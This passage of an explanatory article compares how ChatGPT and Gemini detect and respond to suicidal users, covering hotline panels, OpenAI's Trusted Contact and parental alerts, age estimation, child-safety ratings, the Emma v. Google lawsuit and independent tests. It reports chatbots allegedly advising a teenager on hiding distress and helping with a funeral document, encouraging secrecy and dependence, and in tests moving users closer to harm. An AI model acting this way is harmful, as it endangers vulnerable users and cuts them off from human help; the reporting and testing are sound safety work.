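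Asking Gemini how it recognises danger doesn't help either. Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that the chatbot can give false information about how it works, so if Gemini tells a user that it scans every message for signs of suicide risk, that isn't evidence that it does.

Google's design has one advantage that doesn't depend on undisclosed details. The hotline option stays available once the one-touch interface is active, so the software has to recognise the crisis only once in a conversation to keep the option on screen. However, the model still has to take the danger into account in every reply it writes.

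Google does not appear to have announced an equivalent of safety summaries. It may use methods it hasn't described, so Gemini isn't necessarily worse than ChatGPT at recognising danger.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company warned that these estimates could change significantly, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low numbers.

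The following example is hypothetical except for the 0.15% rate. At that rate, 1,500 of 1,000,000 weekly users would show explicit signs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500. It would raise 1,350 true alarms and 9,985 false ones. Only about 12% of its alarms would be right, although it would classify nearly 99% of users correctly.

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because the second group is so much larger. 1% of 998,500 people is 9,985, while 90% of 1,500 is 1,350. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

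A company can raise the threshold, but it then misses more people. The table compares the first detector with a stricter one, also hypothetical.

| Among 1,000,000 users | Sensitive detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with signs whom it catches | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other people whom it wrongly flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 1,350 | 900 |
| People it misses | 150 | 600 |
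| False alarms | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 12% | 47% |

The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software only shows a hotline panel, the sensitive detector is easier to justify. A user who sees the panel by mistake can ignore it, and nobody else learns of the alarm. Some users who trigger false alarms may also want help, because a person can be miserable without showing explicit signs of suicidal intent. But people who see the panel too often may stop noticing it.

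A message to a relative is different because the company can't take it back. The sensitive detector would send false warnings to 9,985 families per million users in a single week. A message could reveal a private conversation to a parent or partner whom the user fears, or start a confrontation over a line from a short story. Users who learned of such mistakes might stop telling the chatbot when they were in danger, which would leave the detector with less evidence. Relatives might also fail to act on a true warning after several false ones.

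The stricter detector would spare most of those families a false warning, but more than half of its warnings would still be wrong, and it would miss 600 people. To contact relatives without accepting either result, a company needs another check before it sends a message, such as having a trained person read the conversation.

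## What happens once a crisis is detected?

Both chatbots show the user a hotline, but the user has to contact it. ChatGPT also lets adults enroll a Trusted Contact in advance, whom OpenAI's staff can decide to alert. Neither company has announced that it will call emergency services for adults who are a danger only to themselves.

The table shows who would act at each step after a hypothetical user, Tom, types late one evening that he intends to kill himself.

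| Step | Gemini | ChatGPT without a Trusted Contact | ChatGPT with a Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the danger | Software | Software | Software |
| Show a hotline | Software | Software | Software |
| Contact the hotline | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Review the conversation | No review announced | No review announced | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Alert someone he knows | Tom | Tom | Tom, or OpenAI after the review |
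| Call emergency services | Tom | Tom | Tom or his contact |

### Tom's path in Gemini

If Gemini detects a crisis, it shows a one-touch interface with a hotline option. That option stays available for the rest of the conversation, so a user who ignores it at first can still use it later.

If Tom never uses it, nobody outside the conversation learns that he is in danger. Bell and Richardson don't mention any check by Google's staff, alert to a relative or call to emergency services. They also don't mention passing the conversation to the hotline, so Tom would probably have to explain himself again to the counsellor.

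### Tom's path in ChatGPT

ChatGPT first responds to Tom in much the same way. OpenAI trains the model to encourage people to contact a professional or someone they love. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

ChatGPT also shows helplines for the user's own country. In August 2025 it gave these referrals within its replies. By May 2026 it had a message headed "Help is available" with details of the 988 helpline, shown in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Google had promised that Gemini's hotline option would stay available, but OpenAI made no such promise in that post. If the message scrolls out of sight, Tom may depend on the model to bring up the hotline again.

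In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would add one-click access to emergency services and was considering a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT. It listed neither among its safeguards in the May announcement.

### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact also began as one of those plans. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it might let people ask ChatGPT to contact someone for them in severe cases, and it launched the feature nine months later. The announcement and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, give the steps:

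1. Tom opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, say his sister. He has to give her email address and can add a phone number.
2. His sister receives an invitation that explains the role. She has one week to accept, and the feature stays inactive until she does. If she declines or doesn't answer, Tom can choose someone else.
3. Some weeks later, OpenAI's software flags a conversation in which Tom seems to be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister. It also encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to begin.
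4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers decide that Tom may be in serious danger, ChatGPT sends his sister a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.
6. His sister decides what to do.

Tom receives the warning before anyone reviews the conversation. OpenAI says that without a warning, no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will not be notified, so Tom doesn't have to wonder whether his sister secretly knows. The warning also lets him speak to her first, which may go better than a message from a company. But it comes at a dangerous moment, before anyone who could help him knows, and he might close the app. OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time but does not explain whether removing her at this point would stop the notice.

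Human review should prevent some false alarms, but reviewers see only what the software flags, so they can't help the people it misses. OpenAI warns that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

The notice tells Tom's sister that he discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, asks her to check on him and links to advice on how to talk about it. It includes no quotations or transcripts. This protects Tom's privacy, but his sister can't tell whether he described a plan for that night or a passing thought.

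In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI tells contacts that it doesn't expect them to act as counsellors or crisis responders, but advises them to call emergency services if they fear for someone's immediate safety. Under OpenAI's stated policy, the reviewer who has seen the conversation does not call for help, which leaves the decision to a contact who hasn't seen it.

OpenAI's one-hour target covers only the review, and the company has not published how often it meets that target. If the notice goes out by email at half past midnight, the trusted contact may not read it until morning. OpenAI recommends giving the contact's phone number as well, and it tells users that Trusted Contact is "not an emergency service".

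### Who has a Trusted Contact?

If an adult hasn't enrolled anyone, the feature sends no alert, however serious the conversation. It also doesn't work in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to companies and universities. A 20-year-old student who uses ChatGPT through her university would therefore have to set it up on a personal account, and it would cover only her conversations there.

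The feature did not work in ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2026, although OpenAI told NPR reporter Chatterjee that it was working on this. This gap is significant because people can form strong attachments to a chatbot they talk to aloud, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did.

Trusted Contact may also cover fewer situations than OpenAI first announced. In May, the company wrote that it would act on serious concerns about self-harm, but its help page mentions only suicide. The feature may therefore not cover users who injure themselves without wanting to die.

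OpenAI has not published how many people have enrolled or how many notices it has sent. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told Chatterjee that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Chatterjee had reason to doubt that many users knew about the feature, because ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users she asked. It also didn't come up when a colleague set up a new account. When the colleague asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

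According to Raila, ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone writing about suicidal thoughts and severe distress. That may be late, because the user still has to fill in the form and the other person has to accept. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, tried the steps and found them simple, but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

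Wide enrolment would also mean much more work for the reviewers. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated that this would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. If 1% of them had a Trusted Contact and the software flagged each of them once, reviewers would have 13,500 conversations a week, or about 80 an hour, not counting false alarms. At ten minutes each, that would occupy 13 or 14 reviewers around the clock. If 10% had a contact, it would take more than 130.

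### Who calls emergency services?

For adults, OpenAI does not appear to have changed its August 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police.

OpenAI's April 2026 account of its policy is consistent with that. The company wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it described only what ChatGPT writes and shows to the user. It did not repeat the explicit statement that it makes no referrals, so it may have left room for exceptions. On the Trusted Contact help page, it also reserves the right to share information related to the feature with authorities when the law requires it or safety makes it necessary.

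OpenAI has become more active in cases of violence. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company presented these as part of its work against violence but did not break down the total, so the figure is not evidence that it has begun to report suicidal users. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including figures on self-harm.

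In one case, OpenAI gave the FBI information about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The FBI passed it to Brazil's government, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A police visit to a suicidal person has a different purpose, but officers could also find the situation hard to judge if they had only part of the conversation.

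Government agencies can also ask OpenAI for user data in an emergency. They made 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, but that figure doesn't show how many concerned suicide.

Google has not announced a policy on contacting emergency services about Gemini users who may harm themselves, though it may have an internal procedure for extreme cases.

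### Do hotlines help, and do people use them?

Both companies rely on hotlines, so the value of their panels depends on whether people in crisis contact the hotlines and whether doing so helps them.

There is reasonable evidence that a call helps in the short term. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres at the start and end of their calls. The callers became significantly less suicidal during the call. Among the 380 re-interviewed within about three weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall.

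The study had no comparison group, however, and some callers might have felt better even without the call. Only 35% of callers took part in the later interview, and they may have been doing better than the rest. The callers had also all chosen to call, whereas a chatbot shows its panel to many people who have not made that choice.

Evidence on that earlier step is less encouraging. In a randomised trial published in the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* in 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied users of Koko, a mental health app, whose posts a classifier had identified as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to use the crisis services the app recommended. The most common reasons for not using them included just wanting to chat and having thoughts that were too intense.

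The researchers gave some users a short automated exchange designed to address such reasons. Fewer than half of the participants answered a follow-up a few hours later. Among those who did, use of crisis services was 23% higher in relative terms for the group given the exchange. The trial suggests that the text around a hotline number can affect whether people use the number.

A one-touch panel saves people from finding and dialling a hotline number, but it does little for someone who doesn't contact a hotline because they just want to chat. Gemini and ChatGPT may strengthen that reason, because users can already chat with them. Neither company has published how many people who see a hotline panel then contact the hotline.

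NPR describes a case in which a referral was not enough. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT had recommended 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. She used an older version of ChatGPT, so her case does not show how the current version would respond.

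Wilcox told NPR that chatbots "do not connect at-risk people to the right type of interventions". She thinks a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained to assess the risk and can get them into care. Giving a hotline number does not meet this standard, because the chatbot only suggests help and does not connect the user to anyone.

Google's panel partly addresses this objection, since a user who presses the button can reach a trained person in moments. A company could go further and have a counsellor join the conversation, but the user would still have to agree to talk. If the user refused, the company would have to accept the refusal or tell someone else without the user's consent.

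Hotlines would also need enough staff to handle the extra contacts. If one in ten of the 1.35 million people in NPR's estimate contacted a hotline, counsellors around the world would have up to 135,000 more conversations a week, or fewer if some of those people would have called anyway. Google's $30 million for hotlines may help, but neither company has published an estimate of how many contacts its chatbot adds.

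### Should a company alert someone about an adult?

The main argument against alerts is that people may stop confiding in the chatbot. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, and that a free, nonjudgmental chatbot that is always available has an obvious appeal. Someone like Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her, might have written less to ChatGPT if she had expected it to alert them, and would then have missed the hotline referrals.

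However, confiding in ChatGPT did not bring her help from anyone who could visit her. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. If Reiley is right, complete privacy also harmed her daughter, because she could describe her despair every day without anyone acting on it.

OpenAI makes alerts voluntary and warns the user before sending one. Some people at risk want this. Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt, and the participants asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. However, they already belonged to peer support groups, so they had some experience asking for help.

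People who have never told anyone are less likely to enrol. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told Chatterjee that people seriously considering suicide often believe others would be better off without them. She doubts that a chatbot can overcome this belief or replace a professional who helps a patient work out whom to contact, but she sees the feature as another chance to connect people with human support. Requiring consent makes the alerts easier to defend, but they will probably miss many of the most isolated users as a result.

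A company could reach those users only by acting without their consent, such as by calling the police. A therapist may break confidentiality when a patient is in immediate danger, and OpenAI already overrides privacy when a user seems about to hurt others. Its policy therefore depends on judging danger to the user alone to be different from danger to others.

There are good reasons for that judgement. A therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have only some text and an email address. Police at the door can also frighten a person in crisis, and knowing that OpenAI might send them could deter far more people from confiding in ChatGPT than a voluntary alert would. But a reviewer who is convinced that a user will die tonight has a strong reason to act, and this policy leaves the reviewer few options if the user has no Trusted Contact.

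Even a voluntary alert can reach the wrong person. A user might name her partner under pressure, or choose someone who later becomes controlling or violent. He would then learn from the notice that she is vulnerable, though not what she wrote about him. She can remove him, but OpenAI notifies him of the removal, which could provoke him. The warning before each review gives her some time to prepare. A reviewer who reads that she fears him could also decide not to notify him, but OpenAI has not said whether its reviewers consider this.

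## How does each company treat users under 18?

OpenAI offers ChatGPT to teenagers from the age of 13, estimates which accounts belong to minors, and can warn a parent about a crisis if the family has linked its accounts. Google lets parents give younger children access to Gemini and turn it off, but it does not appear to have released crisis alerts for parents by early December 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
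|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People aged 13 and over | Teenagers, and under-13s in some countries if a parent turns it on |
| How the company establishes age | Stated age and an estimate, with a selfie or ID check to correct mistakes | Age on the Google account; the role of Google's own estimate is unclear |
| What it may not say to minors | Romantic language, hints that it has feelings, graphic content | Claims to be human or sentient, simulated romance, content that Google's filters block |
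| What parents can control | Hours of use, voice, memory, images and sensitive content | Mainly whether the child can use Gemini at all |
| Crisis alert to a parent | Yes, for linked accounts, after human review | None announced |

### Who can use each chatbot

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI places people in it automatically if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The rollout began on 18 August.

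Google lets a parent turn on Gemini for a child under 13 through Family Link, its app for supervising a child's account. The age limit differs in some countries, and supervised accounts can't use Gemini in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Teenagers aged 13 and over can manage their own Google accounts and decide whether to accept a parent's supervision, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026).

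On its help page for parents, Google warns that its filters are not perfect and that Gemini is "not a person to confide in". It asks parents to teach their children not to discuss personal problems or secrets with Gemini. The advice is sensible, but a child who has nobody else to talk to is the least likely to follow it.

### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

OpenAI at first relied on the age users gave when they signed up. In January 2026 it added age prediction, which it explained in *Our approach to age prediction*. The software uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics users discuss. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the protections for minors.

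If OpenAI's software misclassifies an adult as a minor, they can verify their age through Persona, an identity-verification company unrelated to Google's persona protections. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate, not the images, which it deletes within seven days. Once a user passes the check, OpenAI stops estimating their age.

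TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had placed some adults, including paying subscribers, in the teen version. The article suggested that new accounts, late-night use or questions about subjects that interest teenagers could mislead the software. Some users objected more to how they had to correct the mistake than to the mistake itself, and one wrote that they would rather delete their account than send a selfie.

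In January, OpenAI promised that these adults would always have a "fast, simple way" to regain full access. By November 2026, OpenAI warned on its help page that age checks were not available to every account. A fault in the mobile apps showed the option to verify age to people who couldn't use it. OpenAI wrote that adults could verify their age at any time if a new estimate had moved them out of the adult version, but it told others to check whether they were eligible.

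Mistaking a teenager for an adult is more dangerous than the reverse, because the teenager loses the automatic protections. For example, a 15-year-old using a parent's account would probably be classified as an adult. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its software makes either mistake. Defaulting to the teen version means the software misses fewer minors, but more adults then have to choose between restrictions and an identity check.

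Some evidence suggests that telling a chatbot the user's age makes it safer. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin described an experiment in which KORA, a non-profit research initiative, tested each model once normally and once after telling it that it was talking to a child of a specific age. Every model scored higher when told the age, by 26 points on average. The average gain for psychological and emotional safety was only 14 points, so even a perfect age estimate would leave much of the problem unsolved.

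Google announced in July 2025 that it would test its own age estimate in the United States, based on signals such as users' searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. It does not appear to have said whether this estimate also determines who gets Gemini's protections for minors. Its help page says the extra filters apply to minors who are signed in to their Google account. A teenager who gave a false date of birth might not get them unless the estimate overrides that date.

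### What the chatbots may say to minors

For users it believes to be minors, OpenAI restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also restricts content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. In August 2026 it added stricter rules about relationships. ChatGPT must not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It also reminds them to take breaks.

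Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said her team had looked for cues that might make a teenager "develop a relationship" with the model, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). OpenAI's system cards now include tests of its rules for minors, on subjects including self-harm and eating disorders.

Google's persona protections have a similar purpose. Google had outlined these companion rules twice before April 2026, although Creative Collaboration reported that it had given no details by then. In February, Google's *The world's information, safely explored* (2026) said the protections prevent "relational statements", role play and explicit claims of sentience. In a March speech, published as *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, Google's Christy Abizaid said they prevent simulated romance,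 flirtatious innuendo and playing harmful characters. It is unclear from these descriptions whether Gemini refuses all role play with minors or only refuses to play harmful characters.

OpenAI's written rules are broader than Google's. Google forbids "explicit" claims of sentience, while OpenAI also forbids ChatGPT from implying that it has feelings. A chatbot can encourage attachment without claiming to be conscious, for example by promising a lonely child that it will always be there.

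Common Sense Media found replies like this when it tested AI Mode, the chat feature in Google Search, with accounts for children aged 11 and 15. Across about 500 prompts on attachment and loneliness, AI Mode and AI Overviews (the automatic summaries above search results) generally turned down romance and directed the user towards other people. But AI Mode wrote "your secret is completely safe here!" and offered to be available whenever the child wanted to "chat, vent" or learn. The tests did not cover the separate Gemini app, so they do not show how well Google's rules work there.

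### What parents can control

OpenAI launched parental controls a month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains the procedure. A parent invites a teenager to link their accounts, or the teenager invites the parent, and the other person has to accept. The parent can then:

- set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT;
- turn off voice mode, memory or image generation;
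- stop OpenAI from using the teenager's conversations to train its models;
- remove the restrictions on sensitive content, which the teenager can't change.

Parents can't read the conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI added study hours, during which ChatGPT guides the teenager through schoolwork by default instead of just giving answers.

The teenager can refuse the invitation or unlink the accounts later. OpenAI tells the parent if the accounts are unlinked, but a parent who never sent an invitation gets no warnings. Common Sense Media said in October 2025 that the controls help only if parents know about them, take the time to link accounts and get their child's agreement. It also said that determined teenagers could easily get around them even then.

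Age prediction partly closed this gap, because teenagers now get the content restrictions without a linked parent. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Associated Press that the aim was to make the teen version safe "even if you don't use parental controls". But alerts still require a linked parent, and a teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts from his parents has an obvious reason to refuse the link.

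Google's main control is simpler than OpenAI's. A parent can turn Gemini on or off through Family Link, and Google sends an email when a child under 13 first activates it. Schools can also block the Gemini app on their accounts. Turning Gemini off removes a young child's access completely, which ChatGPT's quiet hours can't do. But the control is all-or-nothing, and parents can't use it if their teenager's account isn't supervised through Family Link.

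### Who learns of a crisis?

When OpenAI's software detects that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. In August 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders.

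OpenAI's alert to parents shares only the information they need to protect the teenager. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be mistaken and argues that a mistaken alert is better than silence. This risk is easier to defend for a child than for an adult, since parents are responsible for their children's safety. An adult with a Trusted Contact gets a warning before anyone is notified, but OpenAI's announcement of the parental alerts did not mention a similar warning for teenagers.

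OpenAI also wrote in September 2025 that it was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Contacting them would go further than its stated policy for adults.

Common Sense Media (2025) tested OpenAI's alerts in the weeks after their launch and found that they often took more than 24 hours to arrive. Such an alert might still help a teenager whose condition worsens over months, but it would come too late for one in immediate danger. OpenAI may have sped up the alerts since then, but it does not appear to have published how long they take.

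Google does not appear to have offered a comparable alert by early December 2026. The email parents receive about a child's first use of Gemini does not cover what the child writes. Schenck found signs of self-harm alerts in November, but they were still unreleased. Meta introduced alerts to parents in July 2026.

### How child-safety groups rate the two products

Common Sense Media has given ChatGPT and Gemini the same overall rating for young users. In September 2025, it rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Gemini "High Risk", concluding that both appeared to be the adult chatbot with some safety features added (*Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*). Its *Gemini Under 13* also found that the younger version forgot what a child had written earlier in the same chat, which could lead to conflicting advice.

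In October 2025, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It praised the new parental controls and found that the chatbot did well in short exchanges. But ChatGPT struggled to keep its boundaries in long conversations, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios, and often ended its replies with a question that invited another message.

A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab judged ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. All these assessments came before age prediction, ChatGPT for Teens and Google's April measures, so they can't show whether either company has since moved ahead of the other.

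In a more recent assessment of Google Search, Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 tests of AI Mode and AI Overviews between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. The tests included 652 prompts about mental health, and the researchers judged that 214 of those given to each feature called for a hotline or a medical referral. The table shows how often each feature gave one.

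| Subject | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts that called for a referral | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

Common Sense Media requires 95% to pass, which AI Mode achieved only for suicidal thoughts. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. The organisation gave them its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk", partly because parents and schools can't turn them off without blocking all of Google Search.

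The organisation defends its high threshold by arguing that offering crisis resources to people who don't need them is harmless. But the research it cites is about asking people about suicide, which isn't quite the same as repeatedly showing them hotlines.

Google spokesperson Davis Thompson called the prompts "ambiguous and contrived" and said the company could not reproduce the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Google had also told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Axios noted that Common Sense Media receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not currently from Google. The organisation says its funders have no role in testing or scoring, and it has rated ChatGPT as harshly as Gemini.

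KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps by having a language model play a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 and chat with each app through its regular user interface. Another model graded four conversations per app for each of 26 risks. KORA gave failing grades to 47% of the 1,144 conversations and gave no app an A. It also checked each app's settings and policies, which suggested the apps were safer than the conversations showed. These figures combine all 11 apps, so they can't be used to compare ChatGPT with Gemini.

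In KORA's separate test of 32 models, OpenAI's models had a median score of 55% and Google's scored lower. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart, and Gemini 3 models did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models that most often suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult tended to score highest overall. But the test examined the models without the filters, age checks and hotline panels used in products. KORA also acknowledges that a simulated child may not write as real children do, and that its short conversations can't capture an attachment that grows over weeks.

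### Emma v. Google

The parents of Emma, the 13-year-old who used AI Mode on a school laptop, allege that AI Mode caused this kind of harm over several months. They sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a California court on 2 November 2026. AFP described the suit as the first known negligence case against Google over the AI in Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that many schools give to students.

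Emma was in seventh grade in Charlotte, North Carolina. Her parents describe her as a happy girl with top grades who played music, was a Girl Scout and had no history of mental illness. She first came across AI Mode in autumn 2025, when it appeared in response to an ordinary search on her school Chromebook. She began by asking it about schoolwork but later allegedly wrote about her family, stress and self-harm.

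Her parents allege that she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025, the month Google released its Gemini 3 Flash model. Over the winter she became convinced that she had several serious mental disorders. She seems to have noticed that her use was a problem, because she once asked the chatbot "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions".

The parents say the chatbot gave her information about ways to end her life and advised her on hiding her distress from her family and friends. On 13 February 2026 she started a document titled "Funeral", and the chatbot allegedly helped her with it over the next month, suggesting songs and quotations.

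The school's monitoring software flagged the document on 17 March. According to the EdTech Law Center, which represents the family, someone had set up the software incorrectly, and the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. The former counsellor made sure the parents heard about it. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged into her daughter's school account and saw her writing a suicide note. Her father reached her in time. Slashdot, citing the New York Times, reported that Emma had an emergency psychiatric evaluation and now sees a therapist every week.

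The parents say in their complaint that "at no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind", according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). They say they didn't know Emma could use Gemini. They also accuse Google of withholding full records of students' chats from schools and parents, although adults with personal accounts can see their own.

The family claims that Google designed the product defectively, failed to warn of its risks and concealed them. It also invokes a California law on companion chatbots. To support the claim that Google knew of the danger, the complaint cites KORA's finding that Gemini 3 Flash handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. That figure describes the model on its own, and AI Mode may have had other safeguards.

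Google is reviewing the claims and defends AI Mode's safeguards. It also said it had worked with medical professionals and academic experts on features that connect young users with urgent support, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, answered that any safeguards were "obviously insufficient" because Emma could keep returning to the chatbot. The article also reports that Google moved the case to federal court. No court has ruled on the allegations.

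### Which of the April measures would have reached Emma?

Although the alleged events came before the April announcement, the case is a useful test of whom the new measures cover.

The April post did not mention AI Mode. But Google Search has its own hotline panels, and AI Mode gave a referral for nearly all the suicidal prompts that Common Sense Media tried after April. Emma would probably have seen a hotline if she had used AI Mode that summer, and she may have seen one in March. However, AI Mode let testers continue after a crisis or change the topic. Common Sense Media contrasted this with the Gemini app, which tries to hand users over to people and stops some harmful conversations. By July, Google did not seem to have given AI Mode all the Gemini app's protections.

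Emma's parents don't accuse the chatbot of acting as her friend or lover, so the persona protections are less relevant to their allegations than Google's training of Gemini not to validate self-harm or agree with false beliefs. If that training had worked in AI Mode, the chatbot should have questioned Emma's certainty that she was severely ill and urged her to tell her parents. Google did not say whether the training applied to AI Mode.

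None of Google's April measures would have alerted an adult, and Emma was allegedly learning how to hide her condition. OpenAI's parental alerts might not have helped either, because parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to link an account. On a school laptop, an alert to the school would be more likely to work, provided it went to a current employee.

Google's plan to turn off its AI tools by default for schools, announced the day after the family sued, would not necessarily have protected Emma. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that the change is due in 2027 and that schools that reject the tools will also lose Google Search. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026), the new controls will start in the United States, and Google has set no date. Emma's school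 had already blocked the Gemini app, but it would also have to give up Google Search to keep AI away from its students.

Liddell advised schools to do that until Google either removes AI Mode from Search or makes it safe for every student. On 1 December, Washenko (2026) reported another lawsuit, this one a class action on behalf of families, in *Google's push for AI in schools sparks class action suit from parents*.

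## What do independent tests of crisis responses show?

Independent tests published in 2026 suggest that ChatGPT and Gemini both recognise suicide risk in almost every long conversation, but that Gemini writes harmful replies more often. Both also leave out steps that clinicians want, such as naming a suitable crisis service. Most of these tests grade only the text of a reply, and none appears to have measured whether Google's one-touch interface or OpenAI's Trusted Contact leads anyone to get help.

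### Long conversations after the April announcement

The most relevant test took place between May and July 2026, after Google announced its new panels. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the public versions of several chatbots. Most of the researchers work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, and one works for FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit.

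The test consisted of 120 conversations of 20 turns with each product. A language model played six fictional people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, whose histories drew on research into suicide in Singapore. The person had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half the conversations, and a plan in the other half.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then graded every reply, checking for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan, agreeing with harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. It gave a reply one red flag for each kind it found.

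| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with five or more red flags | 35.8% | 16.7% |
| The same, when the user had no plan | 43% | 23% |
| The same, when the user had a plan | 28% | 10% |
| Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk, no plan | 100% | 98.3% |
| Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk, with a plan | 96.7% | 100% |

Both chatbots nearly always recognised the risk, so the difference between them comes from what they wrote afterwards. When the user had a plan, Gemini averaged 0.77 red flags per conversation for moving the user closer to harm, and ChatGPT averaged 0.02. When the user had no plan, Gemini played down or deflected the user's distress 1.73 times per conversation on average, while ChatGPT never did. In those same conversations, each chatbot averaged about 2.5 red flags for taking the place of the user's contact with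 other people.

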